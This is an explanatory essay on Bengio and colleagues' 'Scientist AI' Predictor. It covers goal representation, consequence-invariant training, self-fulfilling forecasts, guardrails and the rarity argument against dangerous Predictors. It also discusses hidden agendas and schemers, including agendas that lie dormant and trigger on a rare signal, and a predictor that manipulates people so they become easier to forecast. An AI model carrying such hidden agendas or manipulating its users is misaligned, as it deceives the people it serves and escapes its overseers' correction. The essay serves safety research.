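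Representing goals should help most in new situations. In familiar ones, cues may be enough. For example, the rule "company announcements are cheerful" predicts most announcements without any model of what companies want. But a company's announcements may become gloomy when it is trying to persuade a government to rescue it, and a model that represents this goal could predict the change.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much a model might gain from representing goals. Suppose 1 per cent of its yes-or-no predictions about people concern new situations. A model with goals is right 90 per cent of the time in every situation. A cue-based model is equally accurate in familiar situations but right only half the time in new ones. If both models assign probabilities that match their accuracy, recording an outcome takes an average of 0.47 bits at 90 per cent accuracy and 1 bit at 50 per cent.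 Over ten million predictions, representing goals saves about 53,000 bits. If describing a planner takes 1,000 bits, it is worth including, as it was for the dot on the grid.

But the saving per prediction is only 0.005 bits, or about 1 per cent of the total, so a network trained to reduce its average error could do nearly as well with cues alone. A learner that compares whole explanations, as the Predictor is meant to, would be more likely to represent goals. The design also requires the Predictor to explain future events by the same causal mechanisms as past ones. "People take efficient routes to what they want" still applies after workmen close a street, unlike "people on this street walk to the station".

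### Representing a goal, planning with it and pursuing it

Even if the Predictor needs latent agents to explain people, that doesn't mean it must become an agent itself. Assuming so would confuse three abilities, which the example of the woman walking to the station can illustrate.

A system might store a variable meaning that a woman wants to reach the station, and it might also run a planner on that variable to predict that she will turn left at the bridge. In both cases the goal is hers, and the system uses it only to make its answer more accurate. The system would be pursuing a goal itself if it chose its answers for their effects, for instance by telling her that the station was closed so that she would go home. A system can represent a person's goal and plan from it without pursuing any goal in this way, just as a historian can work out a general's best plan without wanting the general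 to win.

Bengio and colleagues base their proposal on this distinction. They would allow the Predictor to model planning and deception, and to forecast the effects of its own answers, but training would never reward it for those effects. They call this kind of training consequence-invariant. It would exclude reinforcement learning based on what happens after people read the answers. It would also exclude choosing between versions of the Predictor by their accuracy in use, because a system can become more accurate by making the world easier to predict. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares this to a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then loses on purpose.

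A forecast can change events even if the forecaster isn't trying to change them. Suppose a bank has a 2 per cent chance of failing if a forecaster publishes that figure, but a 90 per cent chance if the forecaster publishes 90 per cent, because customers then withdraw their money. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so accuracy alone can't settle which one to publish. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. The 2026 design instead has the Predictor estimate what would happen after each possible forecast. A separate program would then choose among the accurate ones, using rules that people can inspect.

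A separate program could also turn predictions into actions. After Bengio's talk, an audience member asked whether a system that predicts agents well must itself be capable of agency. Bengio replied that one could build an agent by asking the Predictor what an agent would do to achieve a goal. He argued that the people asking the questions would control this, and could avoid it by asking only about facts. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he also described deliberately building an agent on top of the Predictor.

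Fornasiere and colleagues suggest blocking public users from asking what agents would do, such as how an expert chemist would make LSD. But many factual questions depend on people's choices. One of their own examples of a useful question is whether a policy will reduce carbon emissions, which depends on how drivers and companies respond. The Predictor would still need to predict agents to answer this, so the restriction would limit what users can ask without removing the ability.

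### The argument that hidden agendas are too long

A world model might also contain a goal that nobody intended. Citing earlier work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Bengio and colleagues considered in 2025 whether a theory could explain all the data and also include hidden instructions that affect the system's later answers. They gave two reasons to think such theories would be improbable.

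A theory with a hidden agenda would have both a lower prior and a lower likelihood. The prior halves the probability of a theory for each extra bit needed to describe it. Ten extra bits of instructions therefore reduce the prior by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would need many more than ten. The likelihood would be lower because the network that approximates the theory's predictions has limited computing power, so any computing power used on a secret plan leaves less for explaining the data.

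One objection is that including an agent in a theory often saves more bits than it takes to describe the agent. In the example with ten million predictions, a planner that took 1,000 bits to describe saved 53,000. A good theory of human data will therefore contain many agents, some of them deceptive. The length penalty disfavours only an agenda that the data don't require.

Even that penalty may be smaller than it looks. Once a theory contains a general planner for explaining people, the same planner can describe a hidden agenda, with extra bits needed only to specify a goal and when to pursue it. If this takes 20 bits instead of 1,000, the prior still falls by a factor of about a million, but that is far less than 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

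The penalty also applies to each agenda separately, so many improbable agendas could together have substantial probability, as the possible subgoals did in the mazes. They would not necessarily be dangerous together, because they would push the answers in different directions and their effects might partly cancel out.

The argument from fit is weakest when an agenda does nothing during training. An agenda that only has to check for a rare signal may take almost no computing power, and a theory that includes it would predict the training data as well as the same theory without it. The length it adds to the theory would then be nearly the only thing counting against it.

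### The 2026 replies

Bengio and colleagues accept that the posterior may contain models of malicious agents, but argue that this does not make the posterior an agent. If the evidence supported a hidden schemer, an honest Predictor would report that possibility and include it in its estimates of harm. A guardrail would use those estimates to withhold any answer that would increase the risk of harm too much, so modelling a schemer would make the system more cautious. The Explainer's statements should also show that the prediction depends on the schemer.

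This reply covers agents that the Predictor describes openly. It does not cover a process hidden in the network's weights that makes the answers depart from the posterior. For that case the paper uses a different argument, based on how rare dangerous Predictors are:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

If we sort randomly initialised Predictors into groups with similar training error, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

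The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In its example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 people, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If the mistakes were independent and each had a probability of 0.01, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio makes a similar argument with the board game Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a player needs 100 good moves, random play succeeds with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰.

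Go also shows why rarity is not enough. Programs trained to win find the rare good moves because training rewards winning. The argument therefore depends on C staying small, which is why consequence-invariant training matters so much. Without a reward for harmful effects, training would concentrate on dangerous Predictors only by accident.

The assumption of independence makes the chatbot figure look more reassuring than it should. One mistaken idea about people, such as that a friendly speaker never intends harm, could cause all 10,000 misjudgements. The whole pattern would then be about as probable as that one idea. Latent agents make this kind of error plausible, because the same few variables and the same planner would contribute to predictions about everyone. According to the paper, its theorem does not assume independence, but its estimate of rarity weakens if harmful errors coincide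 with changes that barely affect the training error.

### Unproven premises and critics

The inequality follows from its premises in a few lines, so most of the uncertainty is about C and R. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both to be small but do not prove it for any specific danger. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar training error, but failing to find any would not show that R is small.

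The case for accuracy assumes that factual variables will dominate good explanations, that statements will keep their intended meanings, and that the Predictor will come close to the posterior on the questions people ask. The paper calls for experiments on the first two assumptions. One experiment would give the Predictor pairs of statements that differ only in whether they assert X or report that someone asserted it. So far, the process that turns raw text into communication acts exists only as a list of requirements.

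Even if all these premises hold, the guarantee is relative to the posterior, which can be wrong. In the example of the ten authors, an ideal Predictor would give the claim a probability of 0.67 whether or not the supplement worked. The safety argument also does not cover harm from errors caused by too little data or from people who misuse accurate answers.

Some critics doubt that a system could learn causes without acting, because observations often fit several causal explanations that an agent could tell apart by experiment. Two things would help the Predictor: causes come before their effects, and its data would include experiments that people had already run. This may not be enough to identify human motives, however. A record of someone eating doughnuts every day fits many combinations of preferences and errors, and the most informative test may be one that nobody has tried.

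Others object that a system without goals could still give dangerous advice. If someone asked it how to cure cancer, it might describe a plan that includes building a powerful agent. The guardrail is meant to block such answers, but it would have to predict what people would do with the plan, which again depends on its model of human goals and beliefs.
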